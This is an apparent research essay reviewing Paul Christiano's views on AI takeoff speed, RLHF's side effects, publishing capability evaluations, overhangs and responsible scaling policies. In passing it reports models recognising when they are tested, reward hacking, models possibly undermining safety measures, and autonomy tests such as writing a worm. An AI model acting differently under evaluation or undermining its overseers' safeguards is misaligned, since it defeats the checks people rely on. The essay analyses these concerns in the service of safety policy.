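Both men expected AI to eventually accelerate AI research. The most detailed evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

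The public evidence comes from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

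So far this looks more like what Christiano predicted. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but it was already helping people enough to change the pace. Outsiders also had time to measure the change while it was happening. The doubling was spread over a year rather than coming from a small group's sudden breakthrough, though it still surprised people who study the subject. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions one researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

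There are other ways to read the graph. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later. Another user, dprkay, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the points quite well.

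METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration since then, so outsiders can't check whether those reasons answer nostalgebraist's objection.

If METR is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) calculates from published figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so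 labour must become 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as productive. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Cotra considers this the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because better models would speed researchers up further, which could create a feedback loop. According to her title, the naive extrapolation is superintelligence within a year. That would be the sharp jump Yudkowsky expected, following the gradual start Christiano expected. But by the same arithmetic, it takes a tenfold gain in labour to produce a twofold gain in progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, find that AI progress has accelerated while each further unit of progress has taken more resources, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting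 harder to find. Whether Yudkowsky's or Christiano's picture is right depends on whether the feedback loop outpaces this growing difficulty, and one year of data from one company can't show that.

### A sharp bend at OpenAI

OpenAI's data look more like a jump. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in a little over seven weeks as it previously did in a year.

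Some of the sharpness comes from the method. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a point, which produces a corner even when the underlying change is gradual. The change itself may also have an ordinary explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use. On this account, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up with where it would otherwise have been, and the line should flatten once the backlog is gone.

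Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two broader indices of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December, as a hypothesis, that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A break in one measure at one company, without a matching break in what its models can do, is weak support for Yudkowsky.

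### Where is the four-year doubling?

Christiano defines takeoff in terms of world output, and by that measure his forecast is doing poorly. World output has been growing at roughly 3% a year, far below 19%. In November 2026, Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

In that interview Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If this happens and world output starts its first one-year doubling in late 2027, output must have doubled between late 2023 and late 2027 for the takeoff to count as slow. Three years of 3% growth would raise output by about 9%, so the economy would have to grow by 83% in the remaining year. A LessWrong commenter had earlier made the general point that the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time weaker systems have to double the economy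 first.

Christiano could still be right under the literal definition, because even a superintelligence might need years to build factories and power stations, and output could complete a four-year doubling in that time. But that outcome would not match much of what he meant. He chose output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones, and he expected weaker systems to have transformed the world before the dangerous ones arrived. One critic of the definition argued on LessWrong that humanity would probably pass the point of no return before growth accelerated at all. If so, an AI takeover could happen before the "slow" takeoff.

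Yudkowsky's bet against a four-year doubling of world output before the end of the world looks better than it did in 2021. The bet is still unresolved because neither event has happened.

### Christiano's own verdict

In the November interview, Christiano said he was "generally very happy" with many of his past AI predictions, as Mowshowitz quotes him. That seems fair for his account of how progress would happen, with large companies, enormous investment and AI that helps with research before it can take over the work, but much less so for his dates. In early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and less than five years later he gave superintelligence a higher chance of arriving within twelve months. The later figure is also a forecast, so it can't prove the earlier one wrong, but he plainly no longer believes the earlier one. Mowshowitz, who had expected fast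 progress all along, wrote that even people like him had underestimated it.

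## Does safety work that also speeds up AI do more harm than good?

Christiano thinks his work did more good than harm, and that it brought powerful AI closer by only a few days. He defended RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and in July he made a similar case for telling the public what current models can do. His critics thought he underestimated how much such work helps AI companies. Part of the dispute is whether holding back progress now will cause a faster jump later.

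### Why he worked on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano wrote that since 2015 he had considered training on people's judgements the most straightforward approach to alignment, though he expected the simple version to run into trouble eventually. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to dismissed the approach because they thought human judgements were too expensive. They had little interest in the deeper flaws of a method they considered impractical.

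Christiano wanted to get RLHF working because researchers needed something like it before they could try debate and similar proposals, which also train models on expensive judgements. A working system would also let researchers test their predictions about what goes wrong, and he thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. He also doubted that anyone would worry about a speculative flaw in RLHF before someone had built it.

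The later steps took longer than Christiano had planned. Debate and splitting up tasks turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considered this the best argument that his work had mattered little, since he could have left RLHF to other people and spent those years on ideas that suited small models.

Some critics said that RLHF covers up problems because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF helps them produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers. He thought that without RLHF, companies would hide the same problems with cruder fixes. But he didn't count every improvement to RLHF as safety work, and he wanted researchers to show that a project addressed an important failure.

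### How much did ChatGPT change?

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. A 0.3% speedup over four years amounts to about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished by the claim that RLHF had mattered little commercially. In the comments, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

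Christiano found an extra $10 billion in AI investment implausible until he learned how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside large companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted an increase of that size. He guessed that the extra money would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI. He also worried that a race between more companies would make regulation harder.

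They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF. Christiano thought people were mainly reacting to a free, convenient chatbot after failing to notice two years of progress. He also thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He had seen comparisons between two similar OpenAI models, only one of them trained with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest.

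A few weeks later Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for its aggressive replies. Another user guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that companies can't sell a chatbot without the method. Others answered that Microsoft had just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The episode exposes a weakness in Christiano's comparison, because average quality on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how a chatbot handles people trying to make it misbehave. A large company may care more about that than about average quality.

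If we take Habryka's highest figure and credit RLHF with half of it, the method brought AGI eight weeks closer. That is far more than the few days Christiano estimated, though his estimate covers only his own contribution. Whether the research was worth an eight-week speedup depends on what it achieved. One commenter argued that it couldn't have achieved much, because either companies would have developed RLHF anyway and Christiano's work made no difference, or they wouldn't have and it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that nearly all science works by making things happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the commenter's logic, but Christiano never put a number on the benefits.

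In October 2023 Christiano conceded to Patel that alignment methods will work for anyone, including a dictator who would rather depend on obedient AI than on human officials. Better alignment makes AI more useful, which adds to every other danger AI poses. But he thought it would be crazy to start by removing the one part of the technology that reduces the risk of takeover, when people could limit computing power instead. In the January essay he had compared avoiding RLHF to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that keeping taxes painful would turn voters against new ones.

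### Telling the public what models can do

ARC's evaluations team asked Christiano to write the July essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Some people who worried about AI thought publishing test results would attract investment and show developers what to improve. Christiano wanted the team to publish its test tasks, the results for particular models, and detailed descriptions of what the models did well and badly. He would also let the team reveal small improvements in agent design where the results made little sense without them, but he did not extend this to better ways of training the underlying models.

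Christiano argued that underestimating AI is dangerous in itself. A company that thinks its model is weak won't protect it well enough against theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI can demonstrably do. The people advancing AI fastest already know from daily use what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everybody else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the faster progress it would cause. By 2026 he was reporting that models do notice when they are being tested, which supports his earlier concern.

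One commenter worried that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC's team had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

Christiano's other argument, about language model agents, has held up poorly. These agents are programs in which a model works through a task in a series of written steps. He considered them an unusually safe kind of AI because people can read each step, and he thought they might become as useful as human workers before any serious reward hacking appeared. Habryka predicted that companies would instead use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, rewarding the result and letting the model work out how to reach it. Christiano expected such training to make at most a marginal difference. By September 2026 he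 was warning about agents trained this way.

Habryka was right about where the technology was heading, which removes most of the reason to welcome better agents. This doesn't weaken the argument for publishing test results, which Habryka had agreed with on balance.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also thought that speeding AI up early does less harm than it seems to, because some of the lost time is regained later. In an overhang, an obstacle stops progress while the things progress depends on, such as chips, money and ideas, continue to accumulate. When the obstacle is removed, developers use them all at once.

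Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers normally use all of it for their largest model. A government then freezes the size of models during years 2 and 3. The table shows the computing power behind the largest model in each case.

| Year | No freeze | Freeze, chips keep doubling | Freeze, chips grow 25% a year after year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
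| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 3.9 |

If chips keep doubling, the delay from the freeze is gone by year 4, and everyone has to cope with an eightfold jump in a single year. But if chipmakers slow down because they lose their customers, the two-year delay lasts and the jump is no bigger than in a normal year.

Christiano guessed that speeding up progress on language model agents by one day in 2023 would slow later progress by about half a day, though he thought anything from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also considered a later day about twice as valuable as a day in 2023, because researchers would be able to study more dangerous systems and governments would be paying attention. On these figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost in 2023, so the speedup does no net harm.

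For the same reason, he preferred a world where training a transformative model costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. Developers who are spending close to their limit can't suddenly spend ten times more. He also thought it would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because further progress would have been harder to make and easier to regulate.

But this discount can't apply to all AI progress, because if all of it moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner. Christiano acknowledged this in a footnote, saying that slower progress later probably offsets part of the speed-up from advances in software, while more or better chips speed up later progress too. To the extent that excitement over ChatGPT led to extra chip production, his own accounting implies more harm than the initial speed-up alone would suggest.

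By October 2023, Christiano was less relaxed about the speed of AI progress. He told Patel that if AI were slowed by a year, developers would later make up half to two-thirds of that year by catching up on the easy improvements, leaving a net delay of only four to six months. He still favoured slowing down, and even a pause, because governments had begun to prepare. On these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile only if a month lost later matters no more than one and a half to two times as much as a month gained in 2023. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done net harm by speeding AI up, but much less than a general acceleration would have. Without that publicity, the public might not have started paying attention until GPT-4 or its successor, when there was less time left.

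A commenter on the January essay objected that an overhang does damage only if everyone rushes forward afterwards, and that it would be better to agree not to rush. Christiano assumes in his argument that everyone will.

### Has an overhang ever happened?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers "No" to its title question. Its researcher looked through several hundred graphs for a technology that was held back by an outside event and later caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. Almost nobody improved on it between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars and raised the record very quickly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend.

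The article suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and in the meantime investors and talented people go elsewhere. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its main input, that input also improves more slowly. Christiano accepted this last point when he spoke to Patel. He thought a pause would do harm if Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept expanding production throughout, but that in practice it couldn't keep expanding without the demand from AI.

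One reader of AI Impacts replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper anyway. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, proposed the naval treaty that limited warships between the world wars as an example of overhang. By that reader's count, which gives small carriers less weight, American aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. But a country at war would build ships even without an earlier treaty. The researcher found the tonnage data too unreliable to use and still concluded that overhang was "uncommon".

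OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026 may be a better example, if it did come from a backlog of research and computing power. AI Impacts would not count this case, because the obstacle was technical. It also excludes fibre-optic cables. Their capacity stalled, then caught up with the earlier trend once engineers had made three changes at once. A law differs from a technical obstacle because it can drive away money as well as hold back models.

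### Did early investment use up later growth?

If Christiano was right about investment, the rush to invest after ChatGPT should have made later growth harder. He knew the opposite view, that early spending attracts more spending, but in July 2023 he thought the previous ten years of AI were strong evidence against this.

AI development since then looks more like it has been gaining momentum. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) describes AI investment as an enormous flywheel and argues that progress no longer looks exponential once spending is taken into account. This supports Habryka's fear that ChatGPT's success would feed on itself, but it can't show how much of the boom began with RLHF rather than with better models.

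AI developers may not yet have reached the limits Christiano had in mind. In 2023 he guessed that about 5% of the output of the most advanced chip factories went into AI hardware. If so, production of AI hardware could grow about twentyfold by taking over capacity from other products before developers had to wait years for new factories.

wolajacy opposes a pause because investors would take fright and AI would enter a long winter. For anyone who wants more time, that is an argument in favour. The more AI depends on a continuing flow of money, the less likely it is that a general halt would end in a sudden jump.

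When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued on the group's behalf for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. In 2023, Christiano had been unsure whether speeding up agents was harmful, but by the time Lifland wrote, he had said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

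## What was his case for responsible scaling policies?

In October 2023 Christiano wanted AI companies to publish the conditions under which they would stop developing more capable models. Each company would name the abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current security and safeguards, test for them regularly, and pause if they appeared before better protection was ready. He guessed that very good policies, carried out effectively, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He did not think companies would do enough voluntarily, but he expected their published policies to make government regulation easier.

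### What a policy contains

Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were partly Christiano's idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 while METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, credits him with much of its content and design. METR defines an RSP as a statement of what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. The developer also states when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models, or making them more capable, until those measures improve. "Scaling" includes any gain in capability, whether from a larger model or from better tools and training methods.

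METR wants a good policy to cover five things:

- Limits: which test results would show that going further is unsafe, or might well be.
- Protections: which protective measures the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protection can't improve quickly, and how it will handle the dangerous model in the meantime.
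- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its promises, criticise the policy and see any changes to it.

One of METR's examples is a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The terrorist could use the model as a customer, or could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and get around the safeguards. If the developer can't prevent misuse by users, it can't let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it has to protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing models with that ability until its security is good enough.

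No protection available in 2023 would have been enough for some AI abilities. METR's examples are the ability to cause human extinction and the ability to automate AI research. It suggests that a developer might commit to pausing its own development indefinitely, until the science of AI safety had caught up.

METR hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could support the same policy. Someone who thinks AI will soon be extremely dangerous should expect the policy's tests to halt development soon, and someone who finds the fears overblown should expect development to continue. Both have to trust the tests, and METR wasn't sure anyone could build tests that reliably caught early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

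### One commitment, from the test to the pause

Anthropic (2023) built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level sets the protections required for models of a given capability. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

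A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic was still developing its tests for misuse but had already set a numerical threshold for autonomy.

To test autonomy, Anthropic gives the model a computer with an internet connection and a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The policy lists five examples, including writing a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) and retraining an open-source model to insult anyone who asks about its birthday. The model gets ten tries at each task, with up to about $1,000 of computing per try, and passes the task if it succeeds once. It meets the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks, or three of these five.

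Anthropic counts one success in ten tries as a pass because a developer could probably make such a model much more reliable without much trouble. This makes the test quite sensitive. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing any one task, and about a 77% chance of meeting the threshold of at least three tasks out of five.

Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months and each time a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would reach the capabilities that worried the company. If a model would reach those capabilities at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again by 396 units, still short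 of 600.

The main protection that Anthropic needs before training an ASL-3 model is security. Criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers must be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and a state must be unable to steal them without significant expense. If a model meets the threshold and this security is in place, training continues. Otherwise Anthropic pauses training and analyses how dangerous the model is:

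- If the test was too sensitive and the model is nowhere near ASL-3, Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes training.
- If the model is close to ASL-3, Anthropic does not resume training until it has the required security.
- If the model has already passed ASL-3, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights, and its senior executives consider whether to delete them.

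Better security permits Anthropic to train the model, but before anyone can use it, world-class experts must spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it. Anthropic must also define ASL-4 and write tests for it before continuing to train past the ASL-3 threshold.

Anthropic has several ways out of the commitment. It decides for itself whether a test was too sensitive. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Christiano had joined by October 2023. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, the company could substantially loosen the restrictions in consultation with governments.

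METR suggested a broader exception. A developer could continue scaling if it believes that other developers' scaling is unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A developer that adopts this clause promises either to stop or to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

### The argument of October 2023

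Christiano began his October essay by arguing that AI companies did not understand AI well enough to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and that their security and internal controls were too weak even to train such systems safely. If this did not improve, he thought, development would have to pause at some point.

In 2023, he thought the companies could continue developing AI because existing models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-4 could do real harm, but that failing to control it carried little risk of a takeover or catastrophic misuse. He thought the most important thing for a company was to keep checking whether this was still true and to have a realistic plan for when it wasn't. In the essay, he called it "defensible" for companies or countries to continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and responding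 to rising risk.

Christiano himself would have been stricter. He told a commenter that there was a small but non-negligible risk even before ASL-3. He would have lowered the threshold, or required stronger protection for every model larger than LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released that year. But the decision was not his, so he would state his view and then look for a workable compromise. Another commenter, who had helped to draft Anthropic's tests, put the chance that better software and further training could overcome the key limitations of existing agents at perhaps one in a thousand, and said that a sensible world would therefore not be scaling up at all.

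Christiano wanted companies to publish their plans because a vague promise to improve safety later gives outsiders nothing to check. If a company names the ability, the test and the protection, people can argue about whether the protection is adequate and press the company to do better. A published condition also makes the protection urgent, since the company can't build its next model without it, and makes a pause more likely if the protection isn't ready in time. In a 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka (*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research added that employees can point to a written policy when they object to a decision or blow the whistle.

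Patel asked whether such policies would just slow down the most careful companies. Christiano admitted that a company might accept more risk than it wanted because others were behaving recklessly. He still thought it valuable for the company to have said what it would do in a better world, because it could then name the precautions a rival was neglecting and explain why they mattered. Until then, people had complained about careless developers without being able to point to clear differences between them.

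Patel also worried that if a company paused because its model could help with cyberattacks, it would be telling China which model to steal. Christiano agreed that security had to come early, because a theft would undermine every other precaution. But he pointed out that a company can publish the level of capability it is prepared to handle and raise its protections before any of its models reaches that level, so it doesn't have to announce that it has a dangerous model.

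Christiano did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation, because some developers would never adopt them, nobody would oversee them adequately, and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately. Until that happened, he expected companies' policies to help by showing regulators what was feasible, building experience with the necessary procedures, and making it normal to think that AI development needs serious precautions. METR added that governments could hire the people who had implemented such policies.

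Christiano's least supported claim was that RSPs would make strong regulation more likely. He wrote that he was not an expert on policy and relied on his impression that people with more experience broadly agreed with him. He gave no example of a voluntary scheme that had led to a strong law. The claim is important to his case because he said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. Some critics thought they would, by making the companies look as though they already had the danger under control.

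### Conditions or a pause?

Christiano accepted that a sufficiently strong pause would reduce the risk more than RSPs would. His opinion of a particular pause depended on who stopped and what they stopped doing:

| Who acts | What they halt or limit | Christiano's view in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | Frontier AI development and production of some computing hardware, for a long time and with effective enforcement | Would reduce risk the most, but has major costs and is unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger |
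| Governments, within their own countries | Training of models larger than existing ones until developers add protections, or the rate at which training compute grows | Governments that shared his view of the risk should already be doing this |
| Developers with good RSPs | Their own development of more capable models, whenever protection falls behind | Could achieve most of the benefit of a global pause |
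| Western countries alone | Large training runs, but not hardware production | Effect on risk is ambiguous |

Christiano was ambivalent about a pause in the West alone because development could move to countries with laxer rules and the pause would create an overhang of chips. He preferred RSPs to a global pause because they seemed achievable, not because he thought they were safer, and he did not want a global pause to be the only option considered.

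Patel asked him to imagine a ten-year pause in all AI research, including alignment research. Christiano thought even this would be quite good, as long as everyone knew about it in advance, because governments would have time to debate how to measure and contain AI and to set up institutions to do so. He thought such a pause would have achieved much less two years earlier, when few people were working on these policies.

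Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that RSPs were the most effective way he knew to bring about a pause. He complained that people who called for an immediate pause rarely said what would end it. An open letter earlier that year had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Hubinger asked what was supposed to happen after that. Under an RSP, development resumes when the missing protection is in place.

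A commenter on Hubinger's post accepted that the conditions for ending a pause might look much like an RSP, but wanted development to stop until countries had agreed on those conditions. This would reverse the burden of proof, because under an RSP a developer continues until a test shows danger. The commenter did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the existential risk from each tenfold increase in computing power below 1%. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

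The choice matters most for dangers that nobody has thought of, since a developer can't write a test for them. One reader told Christiano that solving every known problem would not make a model safe, and that regulators would probably respond only to problems they already had concrete evidence of. Christiano considered unforeseen dangers "a totally valid basis for concern", but he replied that nobody could shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted. A company would stop only if somebody convinced governments or developers that such a danger could cause a catastrophe, and he thought a specific published policy gave people more to argue with than vague assurances.

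He was probably right about what governments would accept in 2023. But his answer doesn't reduce the unforeseen dangers, and an RSP protects against them only if some other warning sign happens to appear first. Another commenter on Hubinger's post later concluded that its title was roughly right about policies that governments enforce through international regulation, but wrong about voluntary ones.

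### What he thought of Anthropic's policy

Christiano called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction and wanted other developers to adopt something at least as good. He particularly liked that it specified concrete test results that would move the company to ASL-3. He put the probability that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He also praised the specific security goal and the rule that the board must approve a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it before the company scales past ASL-3.

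Christiano valued Anthropic's sketch of what ASL-4 might require because the requirements were so demanding. The company would need security that could resist determined states, which he expected to be extremely difficult. It would also have to make an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe, and he thought this would take new science.

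He criticized almost the same parts of the policy. The tests were concrete but extremely rough, and he wanted tests more clearly related to the risk. Outsiders had no good way to confirm that Anthropic's security was as strong as the company said, and as far as he knew nobody had yet worked out suitable audits. Anthropic could change the policy just by getting its board's approval and publishing the change, and he would have preferred effective independent oversight. He also wanted more detail about ASL-4 or, failing that, about how the company would decide whether a set of measures was adequate.

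Greenblatt and Habryka thought this last gap was the most important. Greenblatt was not very worried about ASL-3 models, because he saw little danger in systems that could not cause harm mostly on their own. He thought the policy's main value was the promise of ASL-4, for which Anthropic had written what he called an "IOU". He guessed there was about a 60% chance that the company would produce tests and reasonably specific protections for ASL-4 within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 in that time.

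Hubinger explained why nobody could fill the gap in 2023. Researchers could test whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but not whether it would try, which an affirmative case for safety depends on. He feared that if companies wrote down a test too early, they would choose one that was easy to game. Greenblatt thought the most convincing evidence, from understanding how a model works internally, was unlikely to be available within five years, so demanding it would be close to banning further development. For someone who wants a pause, this is an advantage of the policy, as long as the company keeps the requirement when it becomes inconvenient.

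On the podcast, Christiano described what might reassure him about a human-level model in the meantime. Developers would test it in many situations where it might cause harm, including ones where other AI systems were starting to rebel. They would also argue that the model was bad at telling these tests from similar real situations. This argument is much harder to make now that models recognise tests.

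### The word "responsible"

Christiano had doubts about the name "responsible scaling policy". He thought it useful for a company to claim openly that it was acting responsibly, because critics could then challenge it to defend the claim. But he thought it would be bad if the name gave people a false sense of security. A lot of risk would remain even after a tenfold reduction, and he found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". A more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy.

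Other people objected more to "scaling". One commenter said the phrase implies that scaling will continue and that a company can do it responsibly, when neither was certain. Habryka suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments". Greenblatt preferred this name, although it leaves out the protective measures, which help determine when a company has to pause. Christiano was willing to give up the name as long as companies still published a plan linking dangerous abilities to the protections they require and to what happens if those protections are missing.

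### Could such policies cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano claimed that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected stronger signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe. He also thought realistic requirements would probably lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause once their protections were clearly inadequate.

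Let *f* be the share of the total risk that comes from cases where the warning signs or the protections fail. Even if the policy eliminated all other risk, this share would remain, so the policy can reduce the total risk by at most a factor of 1/*f*. A tenfold reduction requires *f* to be 10% or less.

To keep *f* that low, developers have to both notice the danger and respond successfully in at least nine cases out of ten. If each step fails 5% of the time, both succeed about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), which is just enough. If each fails 10% of the time, *f* is 19% and the best possible reduction is about fivefold. Greenblatt, who agreed with most of Christiano's essay, guessed that a fivefold reduction was more achievable than a tenfold one.

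In the comments, Christiano said the standards would need to identify more than 90% of the truly unsafe cases. If they identified exactly 90%, the missed cases alone would use up the whole allowance, and every later safeguard and pause would have to work perfectly.

One commenter called the tenfold claim "wild" because they thought outcomes depend largely on how hard alignment is, and that alignment was somewhat unlikely to be just hard enough for extra effort to make the difference. If alignment is extremely difficult, even perfect tests might lead only to a pause of a few years, which would be too short to solve it. The commenter initially expected a reduction by a factor of about 1.15, or an *f* of 87%.

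Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation as well as voluntary policies, with export controls against countries that refused to take part. He thought this would still need much less political will than an immediate global moratorium. If alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good RSP would require a much longer pause. By then governments would have halted a $10 trillion industry for years, and he thought people might put a thousand times more effort into the problem than a careless world would. If they still failed to solve it, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that humanity could hold off for many more years, until new technologies or institutions changed the situation.

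With his last figure, Christiano's numbers can produce a tenfold reduction in risk only if almost everything else goes right. If 20% of the risk comes from cases where nobody solves alignment during the pause, and humanity holds off in only half of those cases, the other half makes up 10% of the original risk. That is all the risk a tenfold reduction allows, so any added risk from missed warnings or stolen models would exceed the limit. Christiano was sympathetic to the view that more than 10% of the risk comes from cases where developers would have to build AI in a fundamentally different way. He thought that strict policies might push them to do so by making the dangerous kind impractical.

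Another reader defended large effects in general, citing how much regulation had reduced harm from nuclear power, medicines and dangerous workplaces. The sceptical commenter partly conceded and raised the estimate to about 1.25 times, which implies an *f* of 80%.

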